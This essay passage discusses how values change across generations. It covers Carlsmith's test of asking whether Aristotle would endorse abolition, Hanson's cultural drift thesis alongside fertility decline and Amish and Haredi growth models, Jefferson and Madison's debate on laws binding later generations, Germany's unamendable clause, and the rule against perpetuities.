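$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid\text{glad})}{P(\text{worse}\mid\text{glad})}=\frac{P(\text{glad}\mid\text{better})}{P(\text{glad}\mid\text{worse})}\times\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})}$$

If descendants are almost certain to be glad either way, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, so learning that they are glad barely changes the odds.

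People sometimes regret the values they grew up with. Someone raised to despise foreigners may wish for different parents. But this isn't much of an exception, because that person is judging their upbringing by other values they now hold more deeply.

A more modest version of the argument survives. Every earlier generation seems to have confidently accepted something terrible, so ours is probably making mistakes too. This argument relies on human error rather than gratitude. But it needs a standard for judging earlier people mistaken, and our disagreement with them isn't enough.

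### Asking Aristotle

Carlsmith instead asks whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they failed to make us more like them. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree. In that case, a Greek who had preserved slavery forever would have made a mistake by his own standards.

Aristotle's *Politics* gives some idea of how that conversation might go. He thought some people were slaves by nature because they couldn't deliberate for themselves, and that it was right for superior people to rule inferior ones. He also thought households needed slaves, though he remarked that masters would have no use for them if shuttles could weave by themselves. Meeting educated former slaves might have changed his mind about who can deliberate, and a power loom would have removed the need for slaves to weave. His belief in natural rank would be harder to change,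 because he seems to have valued a ranked society partly for its own sake.

Eighteenth-century Britons are an easier case. If Brown is right, many of them felt that slavery was wrong before they became willing to do something about it, so abolition brought their behaviour closer to their existing values. This makes abolition an unusually favourable example for anyone who hopes that ancestors would approve of their descendants. Ancestors may be less likely to approve of changes in attitudes to religion or sex.

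The test is a problem for Hanson, who in *Staying Like Foragers* again attributes modern moral preferences to wealth, health and peace rather than to reasoning. If reasoning did drive abolition, the Greeks might well have endorsed it, but that doesn't reassure us about a future in which values change for other reasons. If Hanson is right that reasoning did little, and the Greeks would reject modern values even after full reflection, then the future went badly from their point of view. Treating their case as a precedent would mean accepting a future that we would reject after full reflection, and Carlsmith asks why anyone should think that is good.

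Hanson could reply that people would endorse some changes on reflection even if reasoning didn't cause them. Pitt's death helped to end the slave trade, for example, and a well-informed Aristotle might still be glad that it ended. Perhaps most past changes were like this. Hanson allows in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that change has benefited us so far, "but maybe we just got lucky". If it was luck, the good results of past changes are a weak reason to leave the next one alone.

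His better reply doesn't depend on gratitude. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he compared people who want to prevent all unwanted value change to political totalitarians. He observed that most people approve of teaching children values but are revolted by brainwashing them so thoroughly that they can't question what they learned. The power needed to stop a bad change could easily do more harm than the change.

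Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort. He answers that people can influence the future without locking in their present opinions, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. He also thinks "brainwashing" is often the wrong word. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who has moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. This argument works for choices about who will exist, but it is less convincing for children, who already exist while adults are shaping their values.

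Carlsmith suspects that the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would object to modern values less than Hanson supposes. If he is right, the history of value change is more reassuring, but only because people in the past would have approved of how values changed.

### Progress by whose standard?

Moral realists, such as C. S. Lewis, think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They can say that slavery was always wrong and that people made progress by discovering this, much as they discovered that the earth goes round the sun. The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and treats history as evidence for realism. As Nathan Cofnas (2019) explains in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Huemer points out that societies around the world have moved in the same direction on slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and much else. This happened too fast for genetic evolution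 to explain, and Huemer thinks culture alone could explain it only through large coincidences. He argues that the simplest explanation is that people are gradually recognizing moral truths.

Brown's history weakens this argument, which would be stronger if many countries had turned against slavery independently. If one unlikely movement began in Britain and British power carried its ideas abroad, the later cases add much less support. Brown also thinks the antislavery campaign led to the campaign for women's rights, so even different reforms may not be independent evidence.

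Cofnas explains the change without appealing to moral truths. Most people dislike being bullied, so foragers restrained would-be tyrants, and ordinary people in later hierarchical societies resisted whenever they could. As societies became safer and less violent, people also grew more sensitive to others' suffering. Self-interest fits Haiti very well, and sympathy fits the British petitioners, who were not enslaved themselves. Cofnas says this doesn't disprove moral realism, since moral truths could exist without having caused the change. A realist can add that sympathy might be how people notice that suffering matters, though Cofnas thinks natural selection explains sympathy without any such truths.

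Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but they can still say that abolition was progress by their own standards. However, this could become true by definition, a worry that *Value evolution* also raises. Suppose a society's values were a single number that moved up or down by 1 at random each generation. Values $k$ generations apart would then typically differ by about $\sqrt{k}$. Values 100 generations ago would typically be about 10 away from today's, and values 25 generations ago only about 5 away. To people today, the past would look like steady improvement towards the present, even though the process has no direction. The next 25 generations would typically take values about 5 away again, which would look like decline.

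This can't be the whole explanation for belief in progress, because many people in the past believed in decline. The ancient Greeks told of a golden age followed by worse ones, and Hindu tradition has a similar sequence. People evidently don't always use their own generation as the standard. But the example still shows that a trend towards our values isn't by itself evidence of improvement.

Carlsmith's test gives anti-realists a more demanding standard for progress. By this standard, abolition was progress from Aristotle's point of view if he would have endorsed it on reflection, whatever we think of it. Realists should also care about the test if they believe that reflection leads to moral truth, but those who doubt this can say that Aristotle might reflect perfectly and still be wrong.

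Nobody can carry out the test, and anyone who imagines the conversation with Aristotle has to supply his answers. They may assume that he would agree with us once he understood, and treat any disagreement as a sign that he hadn't understood. Real slaveholders provide some evidence, but it is mixed. John Newton, who had captained slave ships, later campaigned against the trade. Planters in the American South heard the case against slavery for decades, and many of them came to defend it more strongly than their grandparents had. But they had a great deal of money at stake, so they were hardly reflecting under good conditions.

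Present people also have interests to protect, and may be just as wrong about what they would endorse on reflection. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks most people know is cruel and do anyway. If our descendants give up meat, we might approve after thinking it through, but we would almost certainly vote against it today. If we fixed our values now, we would be fixing the ones we hold before reflection, as Aristotle would have fixed his acceptance of slavery.

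## Falling birth rates and fast-growing religious groups

Nobody knows how the current fall in birth rates will end. In most countries, people now have too few children to replace themselves, while a few strict religious groups double in number about every twenty years. Robin Hanson thinks both trends are signs that cultural evolution has broken down.

### Birth rates in 2026

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates for each age. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the world average has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to keep the population steady without immigration.

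The world as a whole may also have fallen below the replacement rate. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, put that rate at about 2.20 children per woman. It is above 2 because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the United Nations estimated a fertility rate of 2.23 for 2026, and the two economists lowered this to at most 2.19 after adding recent birth registrations. The gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates that range from 2.2 to 2.29, and many countries don't record all their births.

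Thailand's fertility rate in 2025 was only 0.87 children per woman, Colombia's was 1.01, Iran's was 1.35 and Mexico's was 1.51. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the one before. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, nearly thirty years earlier than the UN projects.

Forecasters have often expected very low fertility rates to recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) follows 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from women having children they had postponed, not from a return to larger families.

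### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are a Protestant group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology and usually end schooling at about 14. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 178,000 in 2000 and 411,000 in 2025, a rate of growth that doubles the population about every 21 years. Women typically have six or seven children, and about 85% of the children join the church as adults.

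The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, and more of them live in Israel than anywhere else. The Israel Democracy Institute put their number there at 750,000 in 2009 and about 1.39 million in 2024, a rate of growth that doubles the population about every 17 years. Haredi women in Israel have between six and seven children on average, down from about 7.5 in the early 2000s. The Pew Research Center found in 2016 that 94% of Israelis raised as Haredim were still Haredi, but some Israeli researchers think the figure is closer to 85%.

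A group of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years doubles ten times in 200 years, and ends up with about 410 million members. After roughly 290 years it would outnumber everyone now alive. But the doubling time depends on how many children people have, how many of those children stay, and how old the parents are. If nobody joins from outside, the group's size after $t$ years is roughly

$$N_t = N_0\left(\frac{c\,p}{2}\right)^{t/g}$$

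where $N_0$ is the starting size, $c$ is the number of children per woman who survive to adulthood, $p$ is the share of them who stay, and $g$ is the average age of parents at birth. Six children, 85% retention and an average age of 27 give growth of 2.55 times per generation, which is a doubling every 20 years. The table shows what happens to 400,000 people over 200 years with other values of $c$ and $p$.

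| Children per woman | 95% stay | 85% stay | 70% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 936 million | 411 million | 97 million |
| 4 | 46 million | 20 million | 4.8 million |
| 3 | 5.5 million | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |

Going from six children to four, still a large family by modern standards, cuts the final number by 95%. If people had children at 32 on average instead of 27, the 411 million would become 139 million.

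These rates are unlikely to stay fixed for two centuries. Amish parents raise large families in a peaceful country with good hospitals and many non-Amish customers. In Israel, many Haredi men study religious texts full time, supported by the state and their wives' earnings. Both ways of life would be harder to maintain if the group made up most of the population, and 410 million is more than the present population of the United States.

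The groups may also change as they grow. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that some Amish will rediscover liberal values and split off, which would recreate today's mix of cultures. This has already happened on a small scale, but Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that in Holmes County, Ohio, the strictest Amish churches kept over 90% of their children, while the more permissive New Order churches kept about 60%. If that difference lasts, the Amish of the future will mostly descend from the strict churches.

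### Hanson's cultural drift thesis

Hanson has written about what he calls cultural drift since 2024, and *Our Big Oops* (February 2025) summarises his argument. He argues that humans owe their success to copying one another's behaviour, with selection removing the cultures that copied badly. He compares this process to driving. A driver can stay on the road if the car is slow, the road is fairly straight and the steering responds quickly. If the car speeds up while the road gets more winding and the steering gets slower, the car will eventually leave the road.

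He thinks all of them have got worse over the last three centuries. The world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which merged into a hundred or more national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. That leaves much less variety for selection to act on. Selection has also weakened, because war, famine and disease rarely destroy a whole culture any more. The environment changes much faster because the economy grows much faster than it did in farming times. Cultures also change faster from within, because people admire activists who overturn old morals and seldom check whether the new ones help a society last.

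A simple model shows how these changes combine. Suppose there is a gap between a culture's norms and the norms that would best suit its environment. Each generation, environmental change widens the gap by $v$, and selection closes a fraction $s$ of it. The gap settles at $v/s$, where the two effects balance. If $v$ is 1 and $s$ is one half, the gap is 2. If the environment changes five times as fast and selection is a fifth as strong, the gap is 50. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't need any one of his four trends to be extreme. But nobody has measured $v$ or $s$ for a real culture, and economic growth is a poor guide to $v$, because foragers' values varied a great deal with almost no growth.

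Hanson thinks technology and business practice still improve quickly, because companies can try out a new tool or a new way of paying staff, and those that choose badly soon lose out to competitors. He worries about norms that a whole society has to share, such as when people marry or what earns respect. A couple who ignore such norms suffer for it, even if their choice would work well for everyone. In *AI is Acceleration* he adds that people spent much of their new wealth on keeping love, friendship, parenting and government free of the discipline that capitalism brought to work, so he expects those parts of life to have drifted furthest.

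He describes two ways norms can go wrong. They can change at random, or they can slide back towards tendencies that selection once suppressed, such as laziness and living for the present. The second kind of change is predictable, so biologists might not call it drift, but selection doesn't guide it either.

Low fertility is his main evidence. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he says that healthy species don't decline in times of peace and plenty. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and overspending on schools and medicine. These are much weaker evidence, because each has several ordinary explanations and people disagree about whether some are problems.

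In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson predicts that population and the economy will peak and then shrink, innovation will stop, and the Amish, the Haredim or similar groups will come to dominate the world within a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. The growth rates match, but the early Christians grew largely by converting adults, while the Amish convert almost nobody and so depend on keeping their birth rate high.

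The claim about innovation is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay broadly sympathetic to Hanson, calls it the weakest part of his argument. The claim rests on economic models in which ideas come from people, so fewer people means fewer ideas. Robert Boyd, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson draws on, replies that universities and laboratories have made innovation depend much less on population than it did when villagers improved their tools by chance. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the economics. But Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, and his main doubt is whether it will arrive in time. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt much harder to defend.

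### Will selection bring birth rates back up?

Many economists and biologists expect the fall in fertility to correct itself. People who want large families have more children, and those children partly take after them, so each generation should contain more people who want large families.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the UN's population model. Twin studies suggest that genes account for between 20% and 40% of the differences in how many children people have in modern societies, and they used 30%. The UN assumed that once a country's fertility had fallen, it would hover around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

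$$\Delta f = \frac{h^2}{g}\,(\theta - f)$$

Here $f$ is the fertility rate and $\Delta f$ is its change over five years. $h^2$ is the heritability, 0.3, and $g$ is the number of five-year periods in a generation, which they set at six. $\theta$ is the average we would get if every child reported the number of children in their family. It is larger than $f$ because a family with six children is counted six times and a childless couple isn't counted.

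Including heritability raises projected world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21, and world population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Europe's fertility reaches 2.46, a level it last had in the 1960s.

The size of the effect follows almost entirely from Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes have a Poisson distribution, for which $\theta$ is always $f + 1$. The bracket in the equation is therefore always 1, and predicted fertility rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever else is happening. Over 80 years that adds 0.8 children per woman. The same equation would have predicted rising fertility in Japan and Italy over the last fifty years, but fertility fell in both countries.

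Collins and Page explicitly assume that no new way of life will appear that lowers fertility further. The mechanism they describe is real. In a Danish sample they cite, the 9% of people with four or more siblings produced 15% of the next generation's births. But to raise birth rates, the effect has to be stronger than whatever is pushing fertility down, and so far it hasn't been.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make a more general objection. Their model has two types of women. High-fertility women have $F_H$ daughters each, which is more than one, and low-fertility women have fewer than one. A daughter of a high-fertility mother stays high-fertility with probability $p$. If nobody switches in the other direction, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

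$$p \times F_H < 1$$

and the whole population eventually shrinks with it. So a group can have large families, pass on its habits to most of its children, and still die out.

They also give an example in which daughters of either group can join the other. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom become high-fertility too. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes are clearly correlated, but the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. A correlation within families therefore doesn't prove that a population will recover.

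Their evidence suggests that the condition for growth is getting harder to meet. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, whom they divided by region, religion, education and type of home. Among American women, completed family size fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, for both religious and nonreligious women.

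Both models imply that selection raises fertility. They differ on whether culture can lower it faster than selection raises it, a narrower disagreement than their titles suggest. The economist Tom Vogl finds that transmission within families starts to raise average fertility as a country approaches replacement level, but Arenberg and colleagues note that he has found the effect to be small historically. For most countries, Arenberg and colleagues have the better case.

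By contrast, the Amish and the Haredim could keep growing even if their fertility fell a lot. With six children per woman and 85% retention, $p \times F_H$ is about 2.55. At that retention rate, an Amish population would start to shrink only if women had fewer than about 2.35 surviving children. Arenberg and colleagues explicitly allow for groups like these. The models take family size as given, so they can't be used to predict whether Amish families will still be large in a hundred years.

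Hanson discusses both papers in *How Long Will Population Fall?* and is skeptical of a rebound, since selection didn't restore birth rates in declining Rome or reverse the fall of the last few centuries. The Roman comparison is weak, because Collins and Page report that fertility was barely heritable before modern birth control gave people much choice. The comparison with recent centuries is stronger. A co-author on the 2019 journal version replied to Hanson that anyone who predicts permanent decline has to explain how culture can keep offsetting the effect of selection, which accumulates every generation. One possible answer is that new ways of life keep appearing, each attracting some people the last one didn't.

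Hanson thinks a rebound would limit the damage from a shrinking population but leave the underlying problem in place. Even the Amish, if they took over, might build another rich and peaceful world culture and start drifting themselves.

### Changed values or higher costs

If children have become more expensive, people could have fewer of them without valuing them any less, just as a farmer who buys a tractor no longer needs six workers but still has the same goals. Falling fertility would then reflect a change in means, and showing that values had drifted would require other evidence.

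Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, suggests that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Education takes longer, careers are harder to interrupt, parents spend more on each child, and fewer grandparents live nearby. Small changes in these conditions have large effects on fertility because people can only have a whole number of children. If 15% of women have no children and the rest have at most two, fertility can't exceed 1.7 children per woman.

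Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, think costs and policies explain low fertility less than a broad change in priorities does. In their view, parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, gender and leisure changed and people found more things to do. The demographer Lyman Stone, as summarized in *Fertility Roundup #5*, likewise blames a fall in the number of children people say they want. He thinks people in poorer countries took up Western ideals of family life because they associated them with wealth.

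The evidence fits a mixture of explanations. Cash benefits, parental leave and help with housing raise births, but usually only modestly, so cost isn't the whole explanation. But *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that birth rates have lately fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. These groups don't have the most absorbing careers or the widest choice of leisure, so careers and leisure don't seem to be the whole explanation either.

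Hanson can accept all of these explanations. He lists nine of his own, including contraception, pensions that replace children as support in old age, and long education. In each case, habits that used to produce children no longer do. He claims that a healthy process of cultural evolution would have corrected these habits by now. He asked five AI language models how much slower such corrections have become, and their median estimate was 5.5 times. At that rate, a problem that once took 50 years to fix would now take 275. The estimate is only a guess, since the models had no measurements to work from.

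Another weakness of Hanson's theory is that it fits any cause of low fertility. A better test is where and when the decline began. French couples started having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before couples in most of Europe. France was then a country of peasants with many dialects and local customs, and it was often at war. Hanson thinks roughly these conditions keep a culture adaptive. Weak selection may help explain why low fertility has lasted and spread, but it doesn't seem necessary for the decline to begin.

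### Adaptive in what sense?

A reader of *AI is Acceleration* objected that if an adaptive culture is one that spreads, then peasant cultures weren't adaptive, because modern culture replaced them. How well a culture spreads depends on who counts as its successors. Modern culture is doing badly if its successors are its members' children, but if they are everyone who adopts it, it has done better than any other culture in history. By that second definition, the preference for small families has spread by selection, because people copy those who hold it.

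Hanson has a good answer, although it concedes part of the point. A culture that grows by converting other people's children needs other people to keep having them. Once nearly everyone has joined, its low fertility makes it shrink, and the only groups still growing are those whose children it can't attract. So modern culture was adaptive while it had outsiders to convert, but may not be for much longer. Calling a culture adaptive is therefore not very informative without specifying the period and environment.

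It is less clear why anyone should care. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This argument gives no reason for concern to people who care mainly about those now alive, or who would be content for strangers' descendants to carry on what they value.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that Hanson asks people to look at their culture from outside, but the losses he warns about, such as less technology and less liberal societies, are losses only by that culture's own values. From outside, the Amish replacing a culture that has stopped having children looks like normal selection. Hanson replied that he does want to save things we value, and that the outside view is meant to show people the threat. This is a sensible position, but it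 means that the theory of cultural evolution only predicts the change, and judging it to be bad depends on ordinary liberal values.

Even so, the alarm may be excessive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that perhaps 10% of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, who were strict and had many children, and that many of these descendants are open-minded. The essay also suggests that preserving free inquiry through a few bad centuries with something like a monastery would take fewer resources than reforming the world's culture.

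### Resisting drift and resisting selection

In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026), Hanson expects the world to lose, among other things, democracy, pacifism, gender equality, open intellectual inquiry and the belief that adults shouldn't beat children. He notes that all of these were rare in earlier cultures, and he advises people who want to keep them to mix them into cultures that can last.

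To counter drift, Hanson advises people to keep changing means freely but be conservative about ends. He also wants to restore selection. In 2025 he considered mostly grim options, including splitting the world into isolated groups or bringing back poverty, war and disease. By 2026 he preferred three that use markets. Businesses could run most areas of life, including those now left to families and governments. Small groups could follow market estimates of how well they would survive in future. Large groups could follow market estimates of whether they would achieve some big goal that they couldn't reach if civilization collapsed. For example, a religious community might let people trade an asset that pays according to the community's membership in a hundred years, and adopt whichever marriage customs raise the price. Traders who guessed wrong would lose money, but no community would have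 to die out for others to learn from its mistake. Hanson suggests trying this on corporate cultures first.

Someone would still have to decide what the market should measure. A market that rewards membership would favour anything that raises it, including rules that keep women at home. Selection produced the obedience and strict gender roles of farming societies, so there is no reason to assume that a faster, less violent form of selection would preserve gender equality. Hanson's remedy for drift could therefore destroy some of the values he wants to protect.

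People who want those values to last therefore need to know which danger they face. If their own children are drifting from the values for no good reason, it makes sense to teach the values more carefully and change moral norms more slowly. If the children keep the values but other groups have more children, better teaching at home won't be enough, because it doesn't change the selection term of the Price equation. They would need to have larger families or persuade people from the growing groups to join them.

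Governments have the more forceful option of lowering retention. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents had argued that high school would draw their children away from the faith. If ending that exemption cut retention from 85% to 70%, the table's projection would fall from 411 million Amish to 97 million. But the policy would work by changing what other people's children come to value, over their parents' objections.

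## Jefferson and Madison on laws that bind later generations

When the US Supreme Court sided with the Amish parents in 1972, it relied on a guarantee of religious freedom that Americans had added to their constitution in 1791. A constitution is partly an attempt to hold later people to earlier values, and Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to make one permanent.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

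Jefferson's letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789 starts from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and keep what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society, which may pass it to his child or his creditor, who receives it by law, not by natural right. If a man could make his land answerable for his debts after his death, he could spend several later generations' income from it in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson adds that a society has no more rights than its members have between them, so it can't bind the land in this way either.

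To find a time limit, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he calculates how long it takes for most of the adults who made a decision to die. He uses the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. In a population with that many births a year and the same ages at death, 10,675 people turn 21 each year, and there are always 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years.

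The number of adults in this model never changes, so once half the original adults have died, people who came of age later make up half the electorate. The term depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80, it would be 29.5 years. If people stopped dying, it would never end. MacAskill thinks technology could remove some limits on lasting control, including death.

Applied strictly, Jefferson's premise rules out any fixed term, including 19 years. Suppose 60% of adults support a law. Once a sixth of those supporters have died, the survivors are no longer a majority of adults, and that takes only about ten years even if everyone lives to 80. Someone who turns 21 the day after the vote has to obey the law for 19 years without having had a say in it.

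Jefferson considers debts as well as laws. He imagines that earlier French kings had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France. He thinks the living French would owe the Genoese nothing, because one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. He likewise argues that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19. years", and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force.

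Later generations can repeal laws they dislike, but Jefferson argues that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and members take bribes. An old law can survive after most people have stopped wanting it, whereas supporters of a law that expires have to argue for it again. This is the best argument in the letter, and it doesn't depend on mortality tables.

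Jefferson believed that nobody had raised the question before. But *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Thomas Paine making much the same case in 1786, with a limit of 30 years. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993) calls much of the letter commonplace for its time in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison answered that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead made the improvements, and people who benefit from them owe something in return. A generation may also borrow for purposes that matter to the unborn as well as the living, such as fighting off a conquest whose evils would last for generations. It may even borrow mainly for its descendants' sake, as Madison thought the Americans of his day might have done. He held that the living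 shouldn't owe more than they had received, and admitted that few national debts would meet this condition.

This is a good answer about debts. Madison used it to defend laws containing promises that a legislature can't revoke, but gave other reasons for keeping constitutions. In a video for the Federalist Society, *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman extends it to the US Constitution, as an improvement the living owe the dead for. I doubt it works there. A debt has an amount, and people can pay it off, but nobody can say how much obedience would settle a debt for a good constitution. People can also be grateful for a working government without sharing its founders' views on who should vote.

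Madison's practical objections are stronger. If all laws lapsed on a known date, most property rights would lapse with them. Land would lose value as the date approached, people would have less reason to work hard, and the shrewd would profit at everyone else's expense. A constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings, and the country might be left with no government. These objections apply mainly to letting everything expire at once. Legislatures now often set expiry dates for individual laws, which avoids most of the danger.

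Madison also argued that people tacitly assent to existing laws when they don't expressly object. Jefferson needs this idea too, because a majority can bind a minority only if everyone has somehow agreed to majority rule, and nobody asks each new adult to agree to it. But silence is evidence of consent only where objecting could have made a difference. Tacit consent is therefore a much better justification for laws that later generations can repeal than for laws they can't.

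### Asking each generation again

In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, Jefferson proposed that constitutions provide an opportunity for revision every 19 or 20 years, a milder demand than his earlier one that they expire. He compared a society living under its ancestors' laws to a man still wearing the coat that fitted him as a boy.

Some American states regularly ask voters whether to hold a constitutional convention. New York asks every 20 years and Michigan every 16. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Michigan voters opposed one in an early count on 3 November 2026, and that voters had also rejected one in 1978, 1994 and 2010. The youngest people who voted on Michigan's 1963 constitution are now in their eighties. CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly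 2 to 1* reports an October poll in which 26% of likely voters favoured a convention, compared with 45% of those under 30.

These votes are better evidence of consent than silence is, though people may vote "no" only because they fear the alternative. Before New Yorkers rejected a convention in 2017, unions and Planned Parenthood warned that rich interests could use one to weaken existing rights, according to Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down*.

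Only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence, since he calculated his from death rates and constitutions end because of political crises. The book's *Conclusion* associates long-lived constitutions with wealth and democracy, which gives Madison some support, although rich democracies may have fewer reasons to replace their constitutions. It also lists flexibility as a feature that helps a constitution last. If so, founders who want their constitution to survive should let later generations change it.

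### Germany's unamendable clause

Two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament can amend most of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law* of 1949. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. The drafters remembered that in 1933 the Reichstag had used the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments to give Hitler's government the power to make laws.

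The protected principles are still in force, although parliament had amended the rest of the text 59 times by July 2012, according to *The Basic Law* (2013). It is hard to know how much the clause has helped to preserve them. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates the clause but has never done so. In 1970 the court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the state tap people's phones without telling them or letting them go to court. For most of the time since 1949, large majorities of Germans have wanted to keep democracy anyway, and no government has had both the votes and the will to abolish what the clause protects.

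The sentence protecting human dignity has also stayed the same while its interpretation has changed. In 1957 the court upheld the criminal ban on sex between men on the ground that such acts offended against the moral law. In 2017 parliament annulled the postwar convictions because it now considered the ban a violation of basic rights. A constitution's drafters can choose its words, but later judges and politicians decide what those words require, unless institutions enforced by AI someday take over that decision.

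### The rule against perpetuities

English judges faced the opposite problem, because landowners wanted to control their property forever. From 1285 the law let them grant land that had to pass down the family line. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) recounts that judges later allowed heirs to escape this restriction through a sham lawsuit, and that landowners responded with new devices. The Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682 and later decisions produced the rule against perpetuities. Under this rule, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner created it.

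For example, a woman can leave a farm to the first of her son's children to reach 21, because any child of his will reach that age or die within 21 years of his death. If she sets the age at 30 and no grandchild has reached it yet, the gift is void, because her son might have another child and die soon afterwards. Like Jefferson's term, the limit depends on when people now alive will die, but it adds 21 years.

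The rule lasted about three centuries before many American states gave it up. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on wealth that skips a generation, with an exemption that had grown to almost $13 million per person by 2023. Money placed in a trust under the exemption escapes estate tax for as long as the trust lasts, so families wanted trusts that would never end. By 2003 at least 17 American jurisdictions had abolished the rule for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts, and Dukeminier and Krier (2003) name the tax as the main cause in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) found in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* that states which abolished the rule attracted more trust money. Minnesota replaced its 90-year limit with a 500-year one in August 2025. More than 30 other states already allowed trusts to run for longer than 90 years, according to Gislason &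 Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*.

States that kept the old limit risked losing business to their neighbours. This competition gave the dead power over the living without anyone having to persuade others that they should have it.

The constitutions of nine states still ban "perpetuities", and some call them "contrary to the genius of a free state". Yet five of those states allow perpetual trusts by statute, as *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (Horowitz and Sitkoff, 2014) points out.

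Even a perpetual trust depends on living judges. In 1931 a New York court let the trustees of Joseph Pulitzer's estate depart from terms that tied the money to his failing newspaper, the *World*. Money is also a clumsy way to pass on values. Max Feinberg, a Chicago dentist, left a trust that disinherited any descendant who married outside the Jewish faith, treating them as dead. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the condition in 2009, but four of his five grandchildren had already broken it, perhaps unknowingly. C. S. Lewis worried instead about a power to change what later generations want.

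### Reasons for binding

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case in which binding the future looks reasonable. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his socialist ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. On Parfit's view, people stay the same over time only to a degree, through connections such as memory and character, so the older man may not be able to release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

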